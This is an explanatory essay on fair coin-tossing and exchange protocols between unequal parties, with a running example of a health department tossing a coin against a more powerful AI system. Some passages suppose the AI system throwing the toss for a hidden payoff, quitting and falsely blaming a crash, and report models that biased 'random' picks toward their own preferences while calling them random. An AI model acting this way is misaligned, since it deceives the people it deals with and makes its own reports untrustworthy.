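# Fair protocols between parties with very unequal computing power

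## What fairness means, and the ways one party can out-compute another

A fair protocol is a set of rules that lets parties who do not trust each other toss a coin, exchange signatures or divide goods, so that a party gains nothing by breaking the rules. Cryptographers have worked on such rules since around 1980, though the mathematics of dividing goods is older. Much of the cryptographic work relies on some calculation taking too long for anyone to finish, and it mostly treats the two sides as having equal computing power. But one side may have far more, so a calculation that would take a city government a century might take its counterpart an afternoon.

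Suppose a city's health department and a far more capable AI system, acting for a private laboratory, both want to use a supercomputer for the same month. They agree to toss a coin for it, but they can only send each other messages, and neither will accept a toss it can't see. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) poses the same problem for a divorced couple who live in different cities and must decide who gets the car.

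The two parties need a protocol, which is a fixed set of rules for which message each party sends, when, and how to read off the outcome. An honest party follows these rules to the end. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) defines a round as one exchange of messages, in which one party computes and sends, then the other computes and replies. Quitting means stopping before the end, often after seeing where the result is heading. The paper models a quitter as a party whose every later message is a string of zeroes, and the party left behind must still produce some default output. Bias is the distance between an outcome's probability and its fair value. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 has a bias of 0.1, and a party that bets on heads in a thousand such flips wins about 600 instead of 500.

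### Commitments

The obvious protocol is for each side to send a random bit, with heads if the bits match and tails if they differ. If each side had to send its bit before seeing the other's, neither could cheat. But *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* (Chung, Guo and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a cheater reads the honest party's message before choosing its own, which lets the cheater pick the winner. This assumption seems right when the other party is an AI system that can answer in milliseconds.

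A commitment removes the advantage of speaking second. The sender writes a value on a slip of paper, seals it in an envelope and gives it to the receiver. The sender can no longer change the value, and the receiver cannot read it until the sender later opens the envelope.

A hash function can stand in for the envelope. It turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the output of a good one. To commit to a bit, the department picks a random string, puts the bit in front of it, and sends the hash of the result. To open the commitment, it sends the bit and the string, and the AI system recomputes the hash. Without the random string, the AI system could hash 0 and 1 and see which one matched. The string also has to be long enough that the AI system can't try every possibility. With 40 random bits there are about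 2.2 trillion possible inputs, and a machine that computes a billion hashes a second tries them all in 37 minutes. With 128 random bits, a machine a million times faster would need more than 10<sup>16</sup> years.

A commitment needs two properties. It is hiding if the receiver learns nothing about the value before the opening, and binding if the sender cannot produce valid openings to two different values. Both definitions allow a negligible chance of failure, one that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/*n* as the security parameter *n* (roughly, the length of the secret strings) grows. *Inaccessible Entropy I* (Haitner, Reingold and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two forms of each property. The computational form holds against a party limited to feasible computation, which usually means a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The unconditional form, which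 the paper calls statistical, holds against a party with unlimited computing power.

Dunnill and Doosti (2026) quantify binding in *Statistically-Secure Bit Commitment and Coin Flipping Protocols Based on Quantum Hardware Assumptions*. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the probability that a cheating sender can open a commitment as 0, and *p*<sub>1</sub> the probability that it can open the same commitment as 1. The scheme is ε-binding if the excess, *p*<sub>0</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub> − 1, is at most ε. A sender who has honestly committed to 0 has *p*<sub>0</sub> = 1 and *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0, so the excess is zero. If a sender has *p*<sub>0</sub> = 0.9 and *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.3, the excess is 0.2.

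No ordinary exchange of messages gives both properties unconditionally, because the message the receiver holds fits either one value or both. If it fits only one, a receiver with unlimited computation can find that value by trying every possible opening. If it fits both, a sender with unlimited computation can find the second opening and use whichever it likes. Lorünser, Ramacher and Valbusa (2025), in *Commitment Schemes from OWFs with Applications to Quantum Oblivious Transfer*, conclude that at least one party must be computationally bounded. When the parties have unequal computing power, it therefore matters a great deal whose limits the protocol relies on.

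One property can be unconditional, though. Lorünser and colleagues describe a scheme by the cryptographer Moni Naor in which binding is unconditional. The scheme uses a pseudorandom generator *G*, a function that stretches a random seed of *n* bits into 3*n* bits that look random.

1. The receiver sends a random string *r* of 3*n* bits.
2. The sender picks a seed *x*. To commit to 0 it sends *G*(*x*); to commit to 1 it sends *G*(*x*) combined with *r*, flipping each bit of *G*(*x*) where *r* has a 1.
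3. To open, the sender reveals the bit and the seed.

A sender can cheat only if two seeds *x* and *x*′ exist for which *G*(*x*) and *G*(*x*′) differ by exactly *r*. There are at most 2<sup>2*n*</sup> pairs of seeds and 2<sup>3*n*</sup> possible strings *r*, so the chance that the receiver happened to pick an *r* that allows cheating is at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, however much computing power the sender has. Hiding, however, lasts only as long as the receiver cannot tell the generator's output from random bits.

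Quantum messages do not remove the trade-off. Dunnill and Doosti avoid the trade-off by using a hardware token that they assume nobody can open, copy or tamper with. A weaker party should probably be wary of that assumption, since a counterpart that is better at computing may also be better at taking devices apart.

### Three aims that share a word

The health department wants an unbiased coin, and cryptographers have two standards for that. Under strong fairness, a cheating party cannot noticeably bias the honest party's output in either direction, even by quitting. Under weak fairness, a cheating party cannot bias the outcome in its own favour, but may bias it against itself. The weaker standard is useful because Cleve proved that two parties cannot achieve strong fairness when either may quit, while Blum's telephone protocol achieves weak fairness against a party with limited computing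 power.

Weak fairness is enough for the department, which gets the month if the AI system quits, only while everyone knows which result each side wants. Chung and colleagues treat the parties' preferences as public in their main definitions. Suppose the laboratory has a private arrangement that makes losing the draw more profitable than winning it. The AI system could then lose on purpose, and weak fairness would permit it.

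Chung and colleagues also distinguish a cheater that can only quit from a malicious one, which can send any message. Weak fairness is easy to achieve against a party that can only quit, even if that party has unlimited computing power. That party tosses the coin, and if it quits, the other side gets the prize. A malicious party with unlimited computing power can defeat even weak fairness.

In an exchange, each side has something the other wants, such as a signature on a contract, and fairness means that both get what they want or neither does. *Your Trust, Your Terms* (2024) adds that the exchange should go through if both sides follow the protocol and the network delivers messages on time, and that either side should be able to end it without waiting forever. The computer scientist N. Asokan's stricter 1998 definition, quoted in *Digital currency hardware wallets and the essence of money*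 (2022), requires that neither player receive "any additional information about the other's item" if the exchange fails. This matters for digital goods because most of a secret key may be as useful as the whole key.

According to a 1999 result by Pagnia and Gärtner, cited in the same work, two parties cannot achieve this without a third party they both trust. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) observes that sending everything through that third party is foolproof but inefficient. The usual alternative is an "optimistic" protocol, in which the two sides deal directly and call on the third party only if something goes wrong.

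The remaining aim is a division that gives each side its due share. A common standard for two parties is proportional division, in which each gets at least half by its own valuation. Suppose the department and the AI system could split the month into days and nights. The department puts 60 of its 100 points of value on the days, and the AI system puts 70 of its 100 on the nights. If the department gets the days and the AI system gets the nights, they receive 60 and 70 points. Flipping a fair coin for the whole month gives each an expected 50 points but leaves one of them with nothing. If the machine would stand idle without a deal, the gains of 60 and 70 are the surplus, and how to share a surplus is a bargaining problem that no coin protocol solves.

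### Five ways to be ahead

More machines speed up work that can be divided among them. A hundred people looking for a ring in a field will find it about a hundred times sooner than one person. Searching for the random string inside a commitment can be divided this way, and so can much of the work of factoring. Blum allowed for this advantage in his security assumption, which was that 1,000 CRAY-1 supercomputers working in parallel could not factor a typical product of two 80-digit primes within five years.

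This advantage matters most in exchange protocols. In a gradual-release protocol, the parties hand over their secrets piece by piece so that if one quits, the other can compute the rest in a comparable amount of time, according to *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008). Beaver (1990), in *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems*, objected that an investment firm whose supercomputer is a thousand times faster than a small investor's personal computer can quit as soon as it has enough to compute the rest. For example, if 60 bits of each key are still missing and the investor can test a billion keys a second, the investor needs up to 36 years and the firm up to about 13 days.

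The standard definition of feasible computation ignores constant factors, including a thousandfold lead in computing power. This does little harm in a commitment, where ten more random bits multiply the search by 1,024 and cancel the lead. But in gradual release, the ratio between the two parties stays at a thousand however long the keys are. A later notion, "resource fairness", tries to account for this gap. However, *A New Family of Practical Non-Malleable Diffie-Hellman Protocols* (2011) points out that the protocol may then have to allow for the adversary's computing power up to a constant, and a weaker party is unlikely to know that figure.

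Taking each step faster is a different advantage from taking many steps at once. In a treasure hunt where each clue gives the location of the next, a hundred walkers finish no sooner than one, but a runner does. Models of sequential work therefore allow a party many processors but limit how many steps it can take one after another. Verifiable delay functions, which take a set number of sequential steps to compute but whose results are quick to check, depend on such a model. Beaver's "thousand times faster" does not distinguish a thousand ordinary machines from one very quick machine. The difference is unimportant for guessing keys, but only the quick machine would get through a delay sooner.

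A party may also have better algorithms. Someone who knows that a telephone book is in alphabetical order can find a name in seconds instead of reading from page one. Cryptographic models cover this by requiring security against every efficient algorithm, known or unknown, but the proofs usually assume that some problem is hard, and Beaver notes that most of these assumptions are unproven. *Randomness Certification from Statistically Hiding Commitments* (2026) considers both senders with ordinary efficient algorithms and senders with efficient quantum ones. The distinction matters because an efficient quantum algorithm for factoring exists. Ordinary algorithms also improve. In 2003 mathematicians factored a 160-digit product of two primes, the size Blum had proposed, with a method that nobody had in 1981. An advantage in algorithms is probably the hardest to estimate from outside, because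 a party that has found a faster method has no reason to say so.

Unlimited computation is an idealisation in which a party can try every possibility in an instant. Published work models it through the unconditional forms of hiding and binding, which must hold even against such a party. No real party has this power, but a guarantee that holds against it also holds against more machines, faster steps and algorithms yet to be discovered, so the weaker side need not estimate any of them. Beaver warns that such guarantees can require an unreasonable amount of communication or computation.

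A party that can better predict the other's choices may keep that advantage even under an unconditional guarantee. For example, an older sister who knows that her brother will take the piece with the icing can cut the cake in her own favor. Models of fair division represent this as one party knowing the other's valuations. Prediction can also matter in coin flipping. If a clerk at the health department chooses heads seven times in ten, an AI system that has noticed this can guess right 70% of the time without looking inside the envelope. Blum rules this out by assuming that each party has a true random number generator. Randomness helps less in dividing goods, where people's choices are supposed to reflect what they want.

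### What the protocols take for granted

All of this assumes that messages arrive. Chung and colleagues assume that a message posted in one round reaches every honest party by the start of the next, and that everyone can see when a party has failed to post, giving a public blockchain as an example. On an unreliable network, a party that goes silent may have quit or may have lost its connection, so a rule that penalises quitting could punish an honest party.

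The parties must also know whom they are dealing with. Blum has them sign the important messages, so that each can later prove what the other sent. Software agents have partial equivalents of these signatures. According to *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026), Google's Agent2Agent protocol, introduced in April 2025, uses an existing web standard to let agents authenticate each other. Agents using the protocol also advertise their abilities on "agent cards", which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) calls "fundamentally self-claims". So the department may be able to confirm that the same agent sent every message and still know little about what that agent can compute.

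Finally, something has to make the parties honour the result. Blum wrote a procedure for a judge, who subpoenas the signed messages, forces a reluctant party to complete the protocol and certifies the outcome. The right to sue lapses five years after one party publishes the number on which the coin tosses depend, partly because Blum did not expect the number's factors to stay secret for longer than that. Allen and colleagues suspect that AI agents may feel less bound by promises than people do, and they note that a decentralised network has no operator who could suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a payment. The health department is better placed because the supercomputer centre controls the prize. If the centre can read the messages, it can work out who won and give the month only to the winner.

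## Tossing a coin between two parties: who commits and who answers

The health department and the AI system can toss their coin with a commitment once they agree on which of them makes it. In Blum's protocol, one side commits to a bit and the other answers. If the department commits, the toss has four steps:

1. The department picks a random bit *a* and sends a commitment to it.
2. The AI system picks a random bit *b* and sends it openly.
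3. The department opens the commitment, and the AI system checks the opening.
4. Both sides take the exclusive-or of *a* and *b*, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. The AI system gets the month on 0, and the department gets it on 1.

If the department refuses to open the commitment, or the opening fails the check, the department loses. Blum describes the second step as a guess. This is equivalent because the AI system wins when its bit matches the hidden one.

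The toss is fair if at least one side picks its bit at random. Suppose the AI system ignores the rules and sends 1 nine times out of ten. The department's bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the two bits match with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Likewise, a department that always commits to 1 gains nothing against an AI system that answers at random.

The calculation assumes that neither bit depends on the other. Hiding keeps the AI system from choosing *b* based on *a*, and binding keeps the department from changing *a* after seeing *b*. Any weakness in the commitment biases the toss. If the AI system can guess the hidden bit 60% of the time, it wins 60% of the time. Suppose instead that the department can open its commitment as 0 with probability 0.9 and as 1 with probability 0.3, a binding excess of 0.2. If the AI system chooses *b* honestly, the department needs each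 opening half the time, so it wins with probability (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6, a bias of 0.1, or half the excess.

The random string in a hash commitment must be long enough that the AI system can't find the committed bit by trying possible inputs. A 20-bit string has 1,048,576 possible values, and the committed bit doubles that to about 2.1 million inputs. The AI system can hash these until it finds a match, which takes about a million trials on average. At a billion hashes a second, the search takes about one millisecond, so the department would notice nothing odd about the reply. With a 128-bit string, the search would take far too long, and the bit only has to stay hidden until the AI system has answered.

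### Blum's own commitment

Blum's commitment uses squares and remainders instead of a hash, and it gives the two sides very different tasks. The guesser picks two primes and sends their product *n*. The committer then picks a number *x* and sends the remainder when *x*² is divided by *n*.

With the primes 7 and 11, which are far too small for real use, *n* is 77. Suppose the AI system is the guesser. The department picks 10, squares it and sends 23, the remainder when 100 is divided by 77. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave the remainder 23: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The Jacobi symbol, a sign that a computer can work out quickly, is +1 for 10 and 67 and −1 for 32 and 45. The hidden bit is the sign for the number the department picked. The AI system guesses it, the department reveals 10, and both sides can check the result.

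The AI system can only guess, because two numbers of each sign give 23 and the department was equally likely to pick any of them. The system already knows the primes, and more computing power would not help. The department could cheat if it found a number of the opposite sign that also gives 23, such as 45. But the difference between 45 and 10 is 35, and the largest number that divides both 35 and 77 is 7. Anyone who holds two such numbers can therefore factor *n*, which Blum assumed to be infeasible.

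The AI system could still cheat through its choice of primes. Blum's rules require both primes to leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. With 5 and 13, which leave a remainder of 1, all the numbers that fit a given square have the same sign, so the AI system could read the bit. To test for this, the department asks the AI system for 80 squares and names a random sign for each. The AI system must then return a number that fits each square and has the named sign. An *n* that gives the bit away passes with probability 2<sup>−80</sup>.

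Blum's commitment suits unequal parties if the weaker one commits. The simple hash commitment is less suitable in principle, because with a 128-bit string and a 256-bit hash, almost certainly only one input produces the hash, and a receiver with unlimited computing power would find it.

### If neither side has a limit

If both parties have unlimited computing power and can only exchange ordinary messages, one of them can force the outcome. *Computational Hardness of Optimal Fair Computation* compares this to a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

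Maji, Prabhakaran and Sahai (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Coin Flipping*, draw a protocol as a tree. One party speaks at each branching point, each branch is a message it could send, and each leaf is a final result. Suppose the department wants 1 and the AI system wants 0. A player with unlimited computing power can work backwards from the leaves, marking each point with the party that can win from there. Where the department speaks, it can win if at least one branch leads to a point marked for the department. Where the AI system speaks, the department can win only if every branch leads to such a point. The starting point eventually gets a mark too, and the party marked there can get its result whatever the other party sends.

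For example, the department could send a bit, then the AI system, then the department again, with the majority deciding the result. If both choose their bits honestly at random, each result comes up half the time, but the department can always get 1 by sending 1 twice.

Adding a commitment does not help, because it is another message in the tree. The tree also gives another proof that no commitment can be both unconditionally hiding and unconditionally binding, because with such a commitment, neither side could force the coin in Blum's four steps.

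No real machine could search the whole tree of a serious protocol. If the parties exchange 256 bits, the tree has 2<sup>256</sup> leaves. Maji and colleagues point out that the search needs only a feasible amount of memory, but the obvious method takes an infeasible amount of time.

The argument shows that one party can force its result, but which party depends on the protocol. A toss between unequal parties can therefore still be fair. In Blum's protocol, the committer is the party that could force its result with unlimited computing power, so the toss is safe for both sides if the committer is a health department that cannot factor *n*.

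### What has to be hard

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert, like the multiplication of two large primes. Haitner and Omri note in *Coin Flipping with Constant Bias Implies One-Way Functions* that any one-way function is enough to build a coin-flipping protocol. Researchers have spent decades studying whether such a protocol can exist without a one-way function.

The proofs assume that no one-way functions exist, so a cheater can efficiently invert any function it can compute, and then analyze how far an attack by that cheater could bias the coin. Some of them concern strong coin flipping, in which a cheater must not be able to bias the coin in either direction. This is a weaker requirement than strong fairness, because an honest party that catches a cheat may stop without producing a result.

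Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby gave the earliest of these attacks in 1989. As Haitner and Omri describe it, the cheater behaves honestly until a step where it would gain a lot by deviating, deviates once, and then behaves honestly again. In a protocol of *m* rounds, this biases the coin by roughly 1/√*m*. A protocol with negligible bias therefore requires one-way functions. But over 10,000 rounds the attack achieves a bias of only about 0.01, so it left open whether a protocol that allows a larger bias, such as 0.1, also requires them.

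Maji and colleagues looked for a cheater that gains more. They use a small tree to show how a greedy cheater, which always sends the message that gives it better odds if everyone plays honestly from then on, can fail. Suppose the small quantity in their example is 0.01 and the cheater is the department, which wants the result to be 1. If it goes right, the result is 1 with probability 0.51. If it goes left, that probability is 0.49 under honest play, but the department gets to send another message and can choose a branch where the probability is 0.99. The greedy cheater goes right and gains one percentage point.

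Their "hedged greedy" cheater sometimes takes the branch that looks worse. In this example it goes left 48% of the time and gets the result it wants about 74% of the time. In any protocol, either a hedged department or a hedged AI system can get its preferred result with a probability of roughly three-quarters. The attack requires solving problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. So a coin with a bias clearly below 1/4 can exist only if some of those problems have no efficient algorithm, which is a weaker conclusion than the existence of one-way functions. For protocols with a fixed number of rounds, Maji and colleagues did derive the existence of one-way functions, in a slightly weakened form, even when the protocol leaves the honest side only a small chance of winning.

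Haitner and Omri removed the restriction on rounds for strong coin flipping with a bias below about 0.207. At each turn, their cheater picks a random continuation of the conversation that ends in 1 and sends the next message from it. If both parties cheated like this, the result would always be 1, and each conversation that ends in 1 would be twice as likely as under honest play. That factor of two is the product of one factor from the department's messages and one from the AI system's, so at least one side must contribute √2 or more on average. That side raises the probability of 1 from 0.5 to about 0.707 by cheating alone. Picking the continuation requires inverting the function that turns both sides' random choices into messages and a result, which is feasible if one-way functions do not exist. Most of the technical work in the proof deals with unusual conversations, where the inversion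 may fail.

In *Coin Flipping of Any Constant Bias Implies One-Way Functions* (2021), Itay Berman, Iftach Haitner and Aris Tentes closed the remaining gap by proving that a coin-flipping protocol with any constant bias below 1/2 implies that one-way functions exist. This holds for weak coin flipping too, and even for a bias of 0.499, which guarantees the honest side just one win in a thousand against a cheater. If a vendor offers the department a coin protocol that uses only ordinary messages and claims to assume nothing about hard problems, the department should ask for a proof that one-way functions exist, because the vendor's claim requires one.

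These theorems describe what happens as the security parameter grows, so they do not help with choosing a key long enough to withstand a particular AI system.

### Choosing who commits

*Fair Games Against an All-Powerful Adversary* (Ostrovsky, Venkatesan and Yung, 1993) studies almost exactly the department's position, in which a weak device has to deal with an infinitely powerful one that it does not trust. The powerful device can hide its secrets with ordinary encryption, since the weak one cannot break it, but the weak device has to hide its own unconditionally. The paper shows that, given any one-way function, the weak device can still take part in any game of hidden information of feasible length.

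If the department commits, it needs an unconditionally hiding commitment. Haitner, Nguyen and colleagues (2007) built one from any one-way function, settling a question open since 1992. Such a commitment is binding only if the sender, here the department, is limited to feasible computation.

Their result concerns what is possible, not how much computation it takes. Halevi (1999), in *Efficient Commitment Schemes with Bounded Sender and Unbounded Receiver*, observed that many schemes of this kind depend on factoring and need integers of a special form, so setup takes a lot of computation. Blum's 80-part test of *n* gives some idea of the work involved.

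If the AI system commits instead, the department needs unconditional binding. Naor's 1991 scheme, which uses a pseudorandom generator, provides it. The scheme's hiding is only computational, but that is enough here because the receiver is the department, which has less computing power.

In both arrangements, the only computing limit that matters is the department's. The department has a fair idea of what it can compute, but the AI system has to believe that the department is as weak as it appears and isn't secretly using a powerful system of its own.

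The parties can also use hardware. In *David and Goliath Commitments*, the powerful party, Goliath, builds a physical token that it trusts the other side not to open. David, the weaker party, has to make sure that the token cannot communicate with Goliath, but he need not assume anything about Goliath's power. Goliath can be either the sender or the receiver. One motivating example is an election, where voters may be unable to build hardware that they would trust against the government. This arrangement seems better for the weaker side than one in which both parties must believe the token is tamper-proof, though David still has to be sure that he has blocked every channel out of a device his opponent designed.

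### Coins made with quantum messages

Dominic Mayers, and separately Hoi-Kwong Lo and H. F. Chau, proved in 1997 that unconditionally secure commitment is impossible even with quantum messages. *One-Way Functions Imply Secure Computation* (2020) cites their work as the reason two-party quantum protocols still need computational assumptions. Coin flipping is less demanding than commitment.

Carlos Mochon showed in 2007 that quantum protocols for weak coin flipping, where each side's preferred result is known, can make the bias as small as one likes, even against a cheater with unlimited computing power. At a bias of 0.001, the AI system could win at most 501 of a thousand tosses on average.

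Alexei Kitaev proved that in any quantum protocol for strong coin flipping, at least one party can achieve a bias of (√2 − 1)/2, or about 0.207, enough to win about 707 tosses in a thousand. Haitner and Omri report that André Chailloux and Iordanis Kerenidis later found protocols that come arbitrarily close to this limit, using weak coin flips as a building block. The department and the AI system both openly want the supercomputer, so weak coin flipping would be enough for them.

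Quantum coin-flipping protocols are harder to carry out than to work out in theory. In 2014 a group in Paris ran one on a modified commercial system and did better than any classical protocol could over about 15 kilometres of optical fibre. They had to accept a small chance that two honest parties would get no result. Real devices also give a cheater new ways to cheat, such as sending extra photons in a pulse or, when the toss is going badly, claiming that some photons were lost.

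### Bits that people and language models pick

None of these protocols protects a party whose own bit is easy to predict. The department was safe because *a* was equally likely to be 0 or 1. If *a* is biased, the department's chances depend on the AI system choosing *b* honestly, which the department was unwilling to rely on.

People are bad at choosing numbers at random. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka asked 558 passersby for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. Across this and three earlier studies, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7, as Ansari recounts in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026). A uniform choice would give 10%. When the range was 20 to 29, 27.7% of 166 people chose 27. Kubovy and Psotka think people look for an answer that will seem spontaneous, and 7 seems so because it is not an endpoint, an even number or a multiple of 3. Nobody in these studies stood to lose anything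 by being predictable, so a clerk with a supercomputer at stake might take more care. But a clerk who tries to look random may well choose 7 for the same reason.

Letting a language model choose can make matters worse. Ansari calculated the exact probabilities that 18 families of open-weight models, small enough to run on a desktop computer, assign to each answer when asked for a random integer. In 15 families he could compare the model before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and the choices became less uniform in all 15. He measured the share of probability that would have to move to other numbers to make the choice uniform, so 0 is perfectly uniform. For integers from 1 to 30, Google's gemma-3-4b went from 0.135 before tuning to 0.966 after. When Ansari began the model's reply with the word "Answer", it chose 17 with a probability that rounds to 1.000.

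In the simplest form of Blum's protocol, the committer picks a whole number and the other side guesses whether it is even or odd, so a bias towards either makes the guess easier. For integers from 1 to 100, the median tuned model gave odd numbers 2.09 times the probability of even ones, excluding the endpoints, the multiples of 5 and the model's most probable number. An opponent who always guessed "odd" would be right about two times in three among the remaining numbers.

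Larger commercial models have the same problem. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to simulate a fair coin toss, 50 times in each of four languages. In English, GPT 5.1 answered heads 84% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered tails every time. In Chinese, GPT 5.1 answered heads 54% of the time. An opponent that knew these biases would win 84% of English tosses against GPT 5.1 and all of them against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zheng and colleagues did not let the models reason before answering. An agent that can run code could also call a proper random number generator instead.

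However, giving a model a tool may not be enough. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to break a tie by choosing at random between two leisure activities for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to choose the activities they had rated more highly in a separate conversation. The bias persisted when the models had a clock they could have used to choose randomly, and they mostly presented their picks as random. A model that cares who gets the supercomputer might bias the toss in a similar way, and its own account of how it chose would be poor evidence that the toss was fair.

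Methods exist for evening out a model's choices, but they are not meant for tossing a coin against an opponent, who might still predict the output even if the results look evenly spread. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) presents one such method, with the caution that it is not a cryptographically secure generator.

The random string inside the commitment needs the same care as the bit. When Zheng and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a random four-digit PIN, it kept returning the same one. Similarly, if the department's software derives its 128-bit string from the time of day in seconds, and the AI system knows the hour, there are only 3,600 strings to try. A machine that computes a billion hashes a second would find the bit in a few microseconds. In Ansari's analysis, a cryptographic random number generator scored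 0.004 over 200,000 draws, on the same scale where gemma-3-4b scored 0.966. The department should take both the bit and the string from a cryptographic generator, on a machine that the AI system cannot read.

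## What changes when a party can quit

Suppose the AI system is the committer in Blum's protocol. It has committed to *a* and received the department's *b*, so it knows the result and the department does not. If the result is 0, the AI system opens its commitment and gets the month. If the result is 1, it stops responding and later blames a server crash.

Blum's rules treat silence as a loss, so the AI system gains nothing by quitting. But an opponent may be able to abuse this rule. *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* (Moran, Naor and Segev, 2016) considers an adversary that controls the communication channel. If the department were the committer, an AI system with that control could win by blocking the department's opening. The rule also works only if the toss has a loser. If two agencies toss a coin to decide which of two hospitals to audit, neither result is a loss for either agency.

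Strong fairness avoids both problems by requiring the party left behind to produce an unbiased bit anyway. The obvious fallback, having that party toss its own coin, still leaves a bias of 1/4. The AI system gets 0 half the time by finishing the protocol. Otherwise it quits, and the department's coin gives it 0 in half of those cases, so it gets 0 in 75% of cases overall. *On the Complexity of Fair Coin Flipping* (Haitner, Makriyannis and Omri, 2018) gives the same bias for Blum's protocol.

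Only the committer can see the result and then quit before revealing it. If the department commits, the AI system learns the result only when the department opens the commitment, and by then quitting is useless. This gives the department another reason to be the committer, although the AI system then faces the risk that the department will quit.

### Cleve's limit

Adding rounds reduces the bias but cannot remove it. Cleve proved that if two honest parties always end an *r*-round protocol with the same bit, at least one of them can bias the other's output by 1/(8*r* + 2) or more. For 100 rounds, this bound is about 0.00125.

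The proof follows each party's backup output, the bit it would produce if the other side quit at that moment. Before the first message, the two backups are independent, so if both are fair they match half the time. At the end they are the final results and always match. Each message can change the backup of the party that receives it. A protocol of *r* rounds has 2*r* messages, which together must raise the chance of a match from 0.5 to 1. With 100 rounds, the average increase per message is 0.5/200, or 0.0025.

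An attacker can exploit any message that raises the chance of a match. Suppose the AI system is about to send one and wants the department to output 0. It first works out its own backup:

- If its backup is 0, it sends the message and then quits, so the department outputs its new backup.
- If its backup is 1, it quits without sending, so the department outputs its old backup.

The department's new backup matches the AI system's more often than the old one did, so this attack tends to push the department's output towards 0. A mirror-image attack pushes it towards 1. The two biases add up to exactly the rise in the chance of a match, so one attack achieves at least half of that rise. In Blum's protocol, the whole rise from 0.5 to 1 happens when the committer opens, and each attack achieves a bias of 0.25. A longer protocol can only spread the rise over more messages.

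These attacks take almost no computing power. The attacker runs the honest program, looks at one bit and decides whether to stop. The limit therefore applies even when both parties have equal computing power, and no assumption that certain problems are hard to compute removes it. However, Cleve's proof requires the attacker to know its own backup before its next message is due, and a coin toss with timed delays can prevent this.

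Extra computing power makes quitting more effective. In 1993 Cleve and Russell Impagliazzo showed that a party with unlimited computing power can bias any *r*-round protocol by an amount of order 1/√*r*, even if it sends only honest messages until it quits. As Haitner and colleagues describe the attack, the party tracks the expected result given the messages so far, which starts at 0.5 and ends at 0 or 1. At least half the time, this value jumps by about 1/√*r* or more in a single round. If the attacker's next message would cause an unfavorable jump, it quits instead of sending it. A party with limited computing power often cannot do this, because early messages may contain commitments that hide the likely result.

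Ignoring constants, Cleve's limit for a 10,000-round protocol is a bias of 0.0001, while an attacker with unlimited computing power can always achieve a bias of 0.01. If that attacker can also send dishonest messages, it may be able to force the result.

### Two protocols that approach the limit

The older of the two protocols comes from a 1985 manuscript by Awerbuch, Blum and three colleagues. The parties toss *r* coins in sequence with Blum's protocol, and the majority decides. If the committer quits, the other party tosses the remaining coins alone. Quitting lets the committer replace one unfavorable coin with a new toss, but that coin matters only if the others are evenly split. This happens about 8% of the time with 101 coins and about 0.8% of the time with 10,001. The bias therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√*r*.

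For more than twenty years nobody knew whether a protocol could do better. Moran and colleagues found one with a bias of order 1/*r*, which matches Cleve's limit apart from a constant. It hides the moment at which the parties learn the result. In a simplified version with a trusted dealer, it works like this:

1. The dealer picks a secret switching round at random from the *r* rounds, and a random bit *c*, which will be the result.
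2. For every round, the dealer prepares one bit for each party. Before the switching round, these bits are random and unrelated. From the switching round on, they all equal *c*.
3. The dealer splits each bit into two shares, each of which looks random by itself, and gives one share to each party.
4. In each round, the parties exchange shares so that each can read its own bit. If one party quits, the other outputs its bit from the previous round.

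If a party quits before the switching round, it knows nothing about the random bit the other party is left with. If it quits after that round, the other party already has *c*. Quitting helps only in the switching round, when the party that reads its bit first knows *c* and the other still holds an unrelated bit. But a party that reads a 0 cannot tell whether it is the result or a dummy bit. Its chance of quitting in the switching round is at most 1/*r*, and the unrelated bit differs from *c* half the time, so the bias is at most 1/(2*r*).

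A simple attack almost reaches this bound. An AI system trying to get a 1 could quit as soon as it reads a 0. In a 100-round protocol, the department would then output 1 about 50.5% of the time. Moran and colleagues roughly halve the bias again, to about 1/(4*r*), or twice Cleve's limit, by also hiding which party reads the result first.

The parties can replace the dealer with a joint computation that gives each of them its shares and nothing else. Quitting during this computation is harmless because a party learns nothing about the result from its shares. The computation requires oblivious transfer, in which a receiver chooses one of a sender's two bits to learn. The receiver learns nothing about the other bit, and the sender does not learn which bit the receiver chose.

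Ignoring constants, the two protocols compare as follows:

| Protocol | Bias | 100 rounds | 10,000 rounds | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1/√*r* | 0.1 | 0.01 | A one-way function |
| Moran and colleagues | 1/*r* | 0.01 | 0.0001 | Oblivious transfer |

The majority protocol needs 10,000 rounds to bring the bias down to 0.01, and the newer one needs 100. At ten rounds a second, the first takes about 17 minutes and the second takes ten seconds. With a bias of 0.01, the honest side wins about ten fewer tosses in a thousand, so the department could probably accept either protocol for a toss that decides who gets a single month on a supercomputer. Cleve's limit is more of a problem for cryptographers who want a bias too small ever to notice.

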